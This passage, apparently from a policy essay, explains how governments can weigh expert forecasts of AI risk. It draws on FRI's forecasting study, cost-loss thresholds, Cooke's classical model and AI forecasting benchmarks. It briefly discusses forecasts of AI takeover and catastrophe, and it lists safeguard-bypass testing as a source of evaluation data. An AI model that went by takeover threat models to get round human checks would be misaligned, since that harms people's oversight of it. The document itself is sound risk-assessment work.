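The two groups agreed much more about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

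| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures do not add up because each is a separate median.)

The sceptics therefore mostly expected trouble to come later, and less often expected it to mean extinction. They thought AI would need advances in robotics to gain power in the physical world, that a long tail of important tasks would still require people, and that society might choose not to deploy a powerful system widely. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

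This is the most surprising result of the project, but it shouldn't carry too much weight. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and two groups can arrive at 30% and 40% for unrelated reasons. The result does show that "the risk by 2100 is 0.1%" and "AI will probably turn out fine" are different claims. Several of these sceptics believed the first but doubted the second, and a minister who heard only the first would not know about their doubts.

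### Two ways to count the steps

FRI's fourth explanation was that the groups reasoned differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both groups thought that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

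Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference as a choice of default outcome. Sceptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. If there are five such steps and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 8%. Concerned participants list the things that would have to go right. If there are five of those and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 33%.

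Both calculations use plausible numbers, but their answers differ by a factor of more than eight. A listener can ask an expert who gives one list to try writing the other. If the two lists imply very different risks, the expert's figure depends on which list they started with.

Some readers of FRI's summary objected to calling this a difference in worldview. One wondered whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI, in which case they might be engaging in special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which naturally takes several steps, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

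The first reader accepted this as a likely explanation but did not think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. The reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to want their conclusion to be true, since it would make them some of the most important people in history.

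This is a fair criticism of the concerned group's confidence. But in the XPT, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views about catastrophe. The fact that the superforecasters weren't persuaded is therefore some evidence against the argument, but weaker evidence than if they had a record on questions of this kind.

### How far to trust the results

The concerned group came largely through one funder and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long been interested in AI risk. Its members may have shared sources and assumptions that other worried researchers do not. FRI had asked for people who could explain the concerned view well, and several had good public forecasting records, so the group suited a study of arguments. But its 20% is a poor estimate of what AI experts in general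 believe. The sceptics' 0.12% is also a poor estimate, because FRI had picked them for their low estimates.

The difference in hours is harder to interpret. Sceptics had extra reading to do, and FRI paid everyone by the hour for up to ten hours a week, so the concerned participants could have done more. They may have already known the debate well. But fewer hours left them less time to consider the sceptics' reasons, and they might have changed their views more if both sides had worked for 80 hours.

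The study had 22 participants, so one or two different recruits could have changed the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues say that many of the questions are not reliably better than others. The 121 pairings add little evidence because they reuse the same 22 sets of answers.

The conditional forecasts on which the scores depend may also be unreliable. FRI twice asked the concerned group how likely catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size before 2030. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the same event had gone from raising their estimate of catastrophe to lowering it. Concerned forecasters also often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, but several lowered their estimates substantially when policymakers began to pay attention.

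The 5% figure is therefore best read as a sign that no single question found so far comes close to settling the dispute. Another group could easily produce a different exact number and a different order for the questions below the top few.

### Arrival or effects

Other opponents have found more to agree on. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone develops "strong AGI", which would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that AI may keep failing at mundane tasks even as it saturates most benchmarks, that alignment is unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. Both sides supported transparency and wanted governments to watch for a secret explosion in AI capabilities.

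The five writers chose one another and gave no joint probabilities, so nobody can measure how much closer their views came. Some of their agreement may also follow from how they define strong AGI, since a system that powerful could hardly be normal. Still, the statement shows that they largely agree about what strong AGI would mean, and disagree about whether and how soon it will come.

In FRI's project, the sceptical and worried forecasters gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Similarly, a 2026 study of economists' forecasts found that most of the differences between economists came from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI will become.

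An invented example shows how such a separation works. One economist gives a 50% chance of very capable AI and thinks it would add 1 percentage point to annual growth. Another gives a 40% chance and thinks it would add 5 points. Their forecasts of the average effect are 0.5 and 2.0 points. If they both adopted a 45% chance of capable AI, their forecasts would be even further apart, at 0.45 and 2.25. If they instead agreed that it would add 3 points, their forecasts would be 1.5 and 1.2, and most of the gap would disappear.

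A government that hears "AI will not transform the economy" therefore needs to know whether the expert expects AI to stall or expects capable AI to have small effects. In the first case, rapid progress should change the expert's forecast. In the second, progress on benchmarks is no evidence against the forecast, and the government should look at what happens in the industries that have adopted AI.

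### What a sceptic reveals without changing their mind

Almost nobody in FRI's project persuaded anyone, but the sceptics did say what evidence would change their minds. The median sceptic said that a positive finding by METR would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Their estimate was therefore not a reflexive default, and if METR announces such a finding, anyone can check whether they revise it as they said they would.

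Eve's answer about cyberattacks does not show that her reassurance carries no information, because an expert may have good reasons to consider one kind of event irrelevant. But an expert who considers dozens of varied events irrelevant, including large disasters caused by AI, is in effect saying that no evidence before 2030 could matter. That may be defensible for someone who thinks the danger is centuries away, but then the government should not treat the expert's calm in 2029 as a sign that things are going well.

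The exercise also shows whom an expert would listen to. A sceptic who would respond to superforecasters but not to alignment researchers will probably dismiss a warning from the people who study the problem most closely. Similarly, a concerned expert who trusts only alignment researchers will probably dismiss reassurance from superforecasters, although the concerned group said they would react somewhat if superforecasters changed their minds.

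In the discussions, some sceptics explained what their low numbers meant to them. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

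## What should a policymaker ask for, and when should the answer change a decision?

Someone who puts a risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% can support the same policy, because a decision often depends only on whether the risk is above a certain level. A policymaker who works out that level first will know which disagreements between experts matter and how precise an expert's answer has to be.

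### The cost-loss rule

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Meteorologists apply this rule to questions such as whether a city should salt its roads before a possible frost. If a precaution costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, in any unit, the threshold is 5%.

A government that starts from a 10% chance of danger should therefore take the precaution. Expert A's reassurance lowers the chance only to 9.2%, so the precaution is still justified. Expert B's reassurance lowers it to 3.6%, so the government can skip the precaution and save the money. A warning from A would not change the decision either, because the government was already going to act.

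In the earlier example, where 100 of the 1,000 cases are dangerous, the total cost of precautions and losses depends heavily on the choice of adviser.

| When the government takes the precaution | Total if it costs 5 | Total if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Always | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Only when A warns | 9,095 | 9,380 |
| Only when B warns | 3,800 | 6,200 |

Whether A's advice is useful depends on how much the precaution costs. If it costs 5, following A's advice is almost twice as expensive as always acting, even though A is right in 90.1% of cases. If it costs 20, the threshold is 20% and the government would normally not act, so A's rare warnings save a little money.

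Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it. If the measure in the example only halves the risk, it prevents an average loss of 50 when the danger is real, and the threshold rises to 10%. Officials therefore need evidence about how well the measure works as well as about the danger.

Nobody can put an agreed price on a catastrophe, but a rough estimate of the risk at which a measure becomes worthwhile may be enough. If a measure against extinction from AI is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% in the XPT justify it, and the government doesn't have to decide who is right. It would have to decide if the threshold were 1%, because the two estimates fall on either side. For an enormous loss, the threshold is so low that almost any measure seems to pass, and the harder question is whether the measure would reduce the risk at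 all.

### Eight questions for an expert

Suppose a parliamentary committee is considering whether electricity companies should have to staff manual backup controls, in case people without hacking skills use AI to cause blackouts. The precaution would cost 5 and prevent a loss of 100. A security expert tells the committee not to worry, and its members ask eight questions.

| Question | Uninformative answer | Informative answer |
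|---|---|---|
| What exactly will not happen, and by when? | "AI isn't going to take down the power grid." | "Nobody without hacking skills will use AI to cut power to 100,000 homes for six hours before the end of 2028." |
| How likely is it, and within what range? | "The risk is negligible." | "3%. I'd be surprised if more study took me below 1% or above 8%." |
| How often have similar things happened? | "People have been predicting this for years." | "Government hackers have caused a few such blackouts. I know of none caused by amateurs." |
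| What evidence do you have about this case? | "I have worked in security for thirty years." | "In March, 30 novices used the best available model to attack a copy of the control network. None of them cut the power." |
| What would stop it? | "The grid has many layers of protection." | "Someone has to turn a key at the substation before the switches will move. A better model wouldn't change that." |
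| What would change your estimate, and to what? | "I always follow the evidence." | "If one novice succeeds when we repeat the trial in September, I'll say 12%." |
| What dated forecasts have you made? | "I said the same in 2020, and I was right." | "Forty since 2021, all in this file. My Brier score is 0.12, against 0.16 for always giving the base rate." |
| What do you gain or lose by your answer? | "I have no conflict of interest." | "An electricity company pays a fifth of my income, and I generally oppose new regulation." |

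The answers in the middle column could all be true, but the expert could give the same answers about a grid that was about to fail. The answers on the right give the committee something to check. The estimate of 3% is below the 5% threshold, but the range extends to 8%, so further evidence could change the decision. The March trial is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because if novices succeeded 5% of the time, all 30 would still fail in about one trial in five.

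An expert's answers also have to be consistent with each other. An expert who would go from 3% to 12% after a success in September can't put the chance of that success above 25%, because 25% of 12% is already 3%. If the expert thinks a success is likely, the current estimate should be higher than 3%. The substation key is a mechanism that passes the earlier tests, because an inspector can try to move the switches without it.

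An honest expert may be unable to answer some of the questions. "I have no base rate for this" is still a useful answer, because the committee then knows that the estimate depends on other evidence. Officials can send the questions in writing before a hearing. They should send the same ones to experts who warn of danger, since a warning like "It's only a matter of time before AI causes a blackout" also lacks a date and a probability.

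De Neufville argues that the probability of a single outcome is hard for decision makers to use alone, because they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. If a hearing has time for only two questions, the committee should ask what exactly the expert is claiming and what observation would change the estimate. Officials can look up base rates and the expert's past forecasts and interests afterwards. If the expert can't think of an observation, the committee can ask Yudkowsky's question about the least impressive thing AI will not do within two years.

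### Cooke's classical model

When experts disagree, a government needs a way to combine their answers. Formal elicitation collects and combines experts' estimates by a fixed procedure. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a version called the classical model, set out in full in 1991, which tests the experts first. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease, ice-sheet research and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied the model to a political question, testing experts on past price changes before using their forecasts of future ones.

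The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer predictions on the same subject that resolve soon after the session. A panel on vaccination in 2030, for instance, could estimate figures in an official report due the next month. Unpublished past data on the same subject are a reasonable substitute, and past data from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. The questions should test how well experts judge their own uncertainty, not how much they remember. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

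For every question, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. If M is the number of seeds, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and p is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

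T = 2M × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that of ten true answers, one, four, four and one fall in the four intervals. T is then 0.89 and the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten seed questions. If the counts are instead three, two, two and three, T is 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

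An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the share of the possible range it covers, the score is the sum of p × ln(p / r) over the intervals. For a percentage between 0 and 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages this score over the seed questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts below a chosen calibration cutoff get no weight.

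Suppose a ministry asks three experts to predict the percentage of attempts in which next year's best AI model will complete a simulated attack on the power grid. The ministry would take a precaution if the chance of a success rate above 60% were more than 5%. The calibration cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight | Answer to the ministry's question | Chance of more than 60% |
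|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 50% | 10, 20, 65 | 10.0% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 50% | 5, 10, 20 | 2.5% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0% | 1, 2, 5 | 2.1% |

The last column assumes that each expert's probability is spread evenly within each interval. A simple average of the three gives 4.9%, so the ministry would do nothing, but the weighted average is 6.3%, so it would act. Carla sounds the most certain, but six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, when she should have expected one. She lost her weight in the average because of those misses, and would also have lost it if she had been certain of disaster.

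The gap between Ana's and Ben's calibration scores means little. Hanea and Nane show that two experts with identical outer limits can get these two scores, and that the one with better middle estimates can get the lower score. They advise using the score to identify poor calibration, not to rank experts who are all reasonably good.

### How well the model works

Testing experts is worthwhile because many fail, even on questions about their own fields. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

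It is harder to show that the weights improve forecasts on the questions a government cares about. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) points out that a direct check is rarely possible, because people use expert judgment when they can't observe the answer. Researchers instead set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

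Early results of such tests were mixed. One study found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 cases, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses of larger samples gave conflicting results. Cooke and colleagues have since tested 49 studies with 530 experts, using about 80% of the seeds to set the weights. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49. Their average calibration score was lower than that of equal weights, 0.43 against 0.54, but their ranges were narrow enough to make up for it. Cooke invented the model, so he has an interest in this result, but the data are public.

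The same team also shuffled answers among the experts on each panel. If differences in performance were only luck, the shuffled panels should have looked much like the real ones. They did not, so some experts are better than others at judging their uncertainty.

A government can get much of the benefit of performance weighting without seed questions if it asks experts for full distributions and weights them equally. Cooke and colleagues found that errors from averaging experts' middle estimates were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from combining their distributions this way and taking the middle of the result. The ratio was 1.65 when they compared averaging with the best performance weights, but they had set those weights using the same questions on which they measured the errors. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella.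 The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the middle of the combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is an even worse mistake. If a ministry averages a sceptic's range of 0 to 1 with a worried expert's range of 10 to 11 in this way, it gets a confident forecast of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely.

Critics think the model relies too heavily on a few seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Others object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts don't always score best by stating their real beliefs. Cooke's defenders reply that the cutoff solves this problem when there are many seed questions, but real panels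 rarely have many.

If all the seeds concern AI benchmarks and progress is unexpectedly fast, the true answers may exceed most experts' upper limits at once, and a well-calibrated expert would look overconfident because of a single surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that in simulations with correlated seeds, the usual score could reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, even thousands of seeds are equivalent to no more than about 15 independent ones.

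### Seed questions and experts for AI

Governments are in a good position to write seed questions about AI because they hold results that outsiders have not seen. A panel could estimate:

- an unreleased model's score in a government cyberattack test
- the share of novices who completed a laboratory task in a trial that has ended but is not yet public
- the number of hours testers needed to bypass a new safeguard
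- the number of serious incidents that companies reported to the regulator last quarter
- the percentage of firms using AI agents in the next official business survey

These results depend on different things, which reduces the problem Calleo describes. They would also have exposed errors such as the virologists' forecasts of the Active Site trial. Good answers to such questions are evidence that an expert can judge whether a safeguard will hold next year, but the XPT results suggest they are little evidence that the expert can judge the risk of extinction by 2100.

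Finding people for the panel may be the larger problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought meaningful estimates require people who know both a field such as biology and enough about AI development, and that such people are very rare. Jackson and colleagues expect knowledge of how AI works in practice to spread, so the shortage may ease.

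Until then, a government can split the question between two panels. AI specialists can estimate what a model will be able to do, and grid engineers or virologists can estimate how much harm someone could cause with that help. Each panel would need its own seed questions. The workshop also considered using superforecasters, but left open whether they could judge questions such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. A third option was to have language models stand in for experts. This is cheap, but a model's estimates reflect its training data, and a government would be relying on AI to assess the dangers of AI.

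Jackson and colleagues also warn that many current risk models cover only a few of the ways harm could happen, so their results may be lower bounds. A lower bound above the threshold can justify a precaution, but one below the threshold can't justify going without it, because the dangers the model left out might take the total over.

### AI forecasting systems as a cross-check

By late 2026, AI systems could forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms and from economic and other data. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best of them, from the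 company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions, which is too close to zero to show a real difference. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so more AI forecasts are not necessarily better.

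The ForecastBench result is less direct than the Metaculus one because its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024 and FRI adjusts for the difficulty of newer questions. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that many questions are about sport, weather or finance, where AI benefits from access to data. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a reason to find fault, but FRI acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

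Some systems may also be getting help from other forecasters. ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price on some questions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that nobody has established whether the top systems do more than combine such prices. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Most questions a ministry needs to ask have no market price, so a system that depends on one could do much worse on them.

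Policy questions are often conditional. A minister wants to know how likely a serious incident is with and without a government requirement for AI licences. Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

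Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the minister's question. Governments might introduce licences mainly after an alarming incident, when further incidents are more likely anyway. A forecaster could then correctly give a higher chance of incidents with licences than without, even if licences reduce the danger. FRI is studying whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation by having it forecast a computer strategy game. Researchers can go back in the game, change one decision and see what happens.

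AI systems used for forecasting have underestimated AI progress, just as people have. If a reassuring expert and an AI system both predict slow progress, they may be making the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence.

AI forecasts are most useful for checking parts of an expert's argument. De Neufville says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Officials could use an AI to look for base rates the expert missed and to forecast near-term events the expert's case depends on. They can also give it several versions of a case to see whether its answer changes with the evidence. If the expert's estimate is 3% and the AI's is 15%, the expert should explain the difference before the government relies on either number.

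### False alarms and reversible measures

A government that takes a precaution against a 5% risk will find it unnecessary 19 times out of 20. The cost-loss rule still recommends the precaution if it costs little enough compared with the possible loss, so many false alarms do not show that the decisions were wrong. Auditors should check whether the evidence at the time justified the probability. If they punish every unnecessary precaution, advisers will learn to give reassurance, as the advisers did on Alexander's volcanic island.

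A false alarm can do harm beyond the expense of the precaution, because people may ignore the next warning. Suppose each unnecessary precaution costs 5 directly and does harm equivalent to another 3 by reducing trust. The threshold for acting then rises from 5% to about 7.8%. A government can limit the loss of trust by publishing the probability along with the precaution, so that people don't mistake a 6% risk for a prediction of disaster.

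The government can often also delay a decision to learn more. Suppose delaying the release of an AI system while testers look for a danger costs 1, the full precaution still costs 5, and the loss would be 100. The government takes the full precaution only if the testers find something, and they never raise a false alarm.

| Policy | Average cost if the risk is 3.6% | Average cost if the risk is 10% |
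|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Take the full precaution now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Delay, with a test that finds 95% of dangers | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Delay, with a test that finds 20% of dangers | 3.9 | 9.1 |

Delaying to run the better test is the best choice whether or not the government believes Expert B's reassurance, but delaying to run the worse test never is. If the risk is 10% before testing, a clean result from the worse test still leaves an 8.2% chance of danger. The government should then take the full precaution anyway, so the delay would have wasted time.

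Delay is most valuable before a step that nobody can undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it can't recall the copies. Officials should demand stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes weights than before it offers the same model as an online service. They should also be able to say what they expect to learn during a delay, since waiting has drawbacks too.

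### Agreeing in advance what will trigger action

The expert in the electricity example said that one successful novice would raise the estimate from 3% to 12%. The committee's threshold is 5%, so it can commit now to taking the precaution if a novice succeeds. Committing in advance prevents the expert from explaining the result away and the committee from demanding another study because acting has become inconvenient.

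A trigger needs a specific event, someone to measure it, an action and a deadline. The committee could write: "If any novice in the September trial cuts the power, electricity companies must staff their backup controls within 30 days." Many existing commitments are vaguer. Companies use "meaningful uplift", for example, to describe the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues point out that phrases like this lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. California's Senate Bill 53 is more precise about the harm it covers, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

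A company that would be worse off if a trigger were met should not be the only one measuring whether it has been. Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration showed that a result can be close enough to the line for wording and judgment to matter. Workshop participants wanted independent evaluators to be able to challenge companies' risk models, and thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

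Participants generally agreed that experts should update a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, without waiting for a scheduled review. Examples include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or the failure of an assumption, though nobody can list every important event in advance. Participants also recommended recording each assumption and the evidence for it, so that officials can see which estimates to revisit. For example, if the electricity companies replaced the substation keys with remote switches, the expert's 3% estimate would no longer apply, even if no novice had ever succeeded.

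The government can also agree in advance on what would end a precaution. The committee might let companies stop staffing the backup controls if novices fail in three further trials, each with a newer model and enough participants to detect a 5% success rate. Each trial would need 59 novices, almost twice as many as took part in March, to have a 95% chance of at least one success at that rate.
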